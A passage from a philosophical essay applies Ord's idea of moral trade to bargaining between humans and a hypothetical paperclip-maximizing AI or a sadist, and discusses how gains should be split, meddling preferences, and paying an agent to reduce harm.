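Much ordinary cooperation doesn't require either side to respect the other's goals. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause in return for a small inconvenience. Victoria, who cares somewhat about poverty but wouldn't have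 given that much for its own sake, roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

Paul doesn't have to change his mind about animals to make a deal with Victoria, and humans don't have to see any point in paperclips to accept the deal at the bend in the two-stock example. Once the friends have made their deal, Paul owes Victoria his part of it because he agreed to it.

Such trades can work even when the two sides want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. If each believed that their own side's campaigners were twice as effective as the other's, each would think the original donations had a net value of $500 to their cause. They should still agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam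 if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their cause. Humans and Clippy have no shared cause like Oxfam, because Clippy cares only about paperclips. But if humans were spending 10 tonnes of material on destroying paperclips and Clippy was spending 10 tonnes on replacing them, both could stop and use the material for their own purposes.

In one way, Clippy is an easier trading partner than a friend. Ord notes that Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul has to trust that she wouldn't have increased her donations anyway. Friends face this problem because they often want to help each other. It hardly arises with a greengrocer, who wouldn't have given you the vegetables for free, or with Clippy, which wouldn't have made food for humans out of kindness.

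Ord leaves the division of the gains to bargaining theory. His argument supports trading with a party whose goals seem worthless, and keeping your word afterwards. It gives no reason to share with a party that has nothing to trade.

### Worthless goals and bad ones

Paperclips are useless to humans beyond a certain number, but they don't hurt anyone. Suppose instead that the other party is a sadist who would use its share of the 100 tonnes to make beings suffer. Each tonne it receives leaves less for humans and also causes suffering that they care about. If the human utility function includes this suffering, both standard rules give the sadist less than they would give Clippy.

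| Harm from each tonne the other side gets, in tonnes of human good | Most that humans would give up | Split (humans, other side) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Clippy) | 100 | 50, 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 75, 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 87.5, 12.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 95, 5 |

The rules therefore distinguish between worthless goals and bad ones, but for a poor reason, because they compensate for dislike whether or not there is any harm. They would give humans just as much extra if humans only hated the sight of paperclips, and a bigot could claim compensation for having to live near people of another religion. Clippy could try to claim it too, by changing itself so that human happiness counted as a loss. But if we ignore all such meddling preferences, the sadist gets 50 tonnes, the same as a stamp collector. Deciding which objections count requires a moral judgement about harm, which bargaining theory doesn't supply.

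Carlsmith thinks that a human who woke up among peaceful paperclip makers should mostly leave them alone, even if the human had the power to take over. But he thinks that preventing harm to others, such as torture or slavery, can justify interfering in someone else's territory.

The 12.5 tonnes in the third row are also hard to defend. Humans and the sadist both prefer that deal to leaving the material locked up, but the victims have no say in it. On Scanlon's view, they could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A strict consequentialist might accept the deal if the human gains were large enough, while someone who thinks it is always wrong to supply a torturer would refuse however large they were. Ord allows for such a refusal, since he excludes from trades anything that one of the parties believes it must never do. He also warns that trades can make the world worse by the standards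 of people who weren't involved.

Paying someone to do less harm is easier to justify, and Ord suggests that Victoria could pay strangers to give up meat. Humans could make a similar offer to Clippy in the factory described earlier, giving it a tonne of metal to replace the minds that suffer with minds that don't. But people may start doing harm in order to be paid to stop. In Ord's example, someone who thinks animals have no moral value takes up eating meat for the payment. He expects people to stop making such offers if they come to believe that the offers do more harm than good. Humans could refuse to trade for the removal of any suffering that Clippy added after it learned about the offer, but if Clippy had already added it, the minds in the factory would go on suffering.
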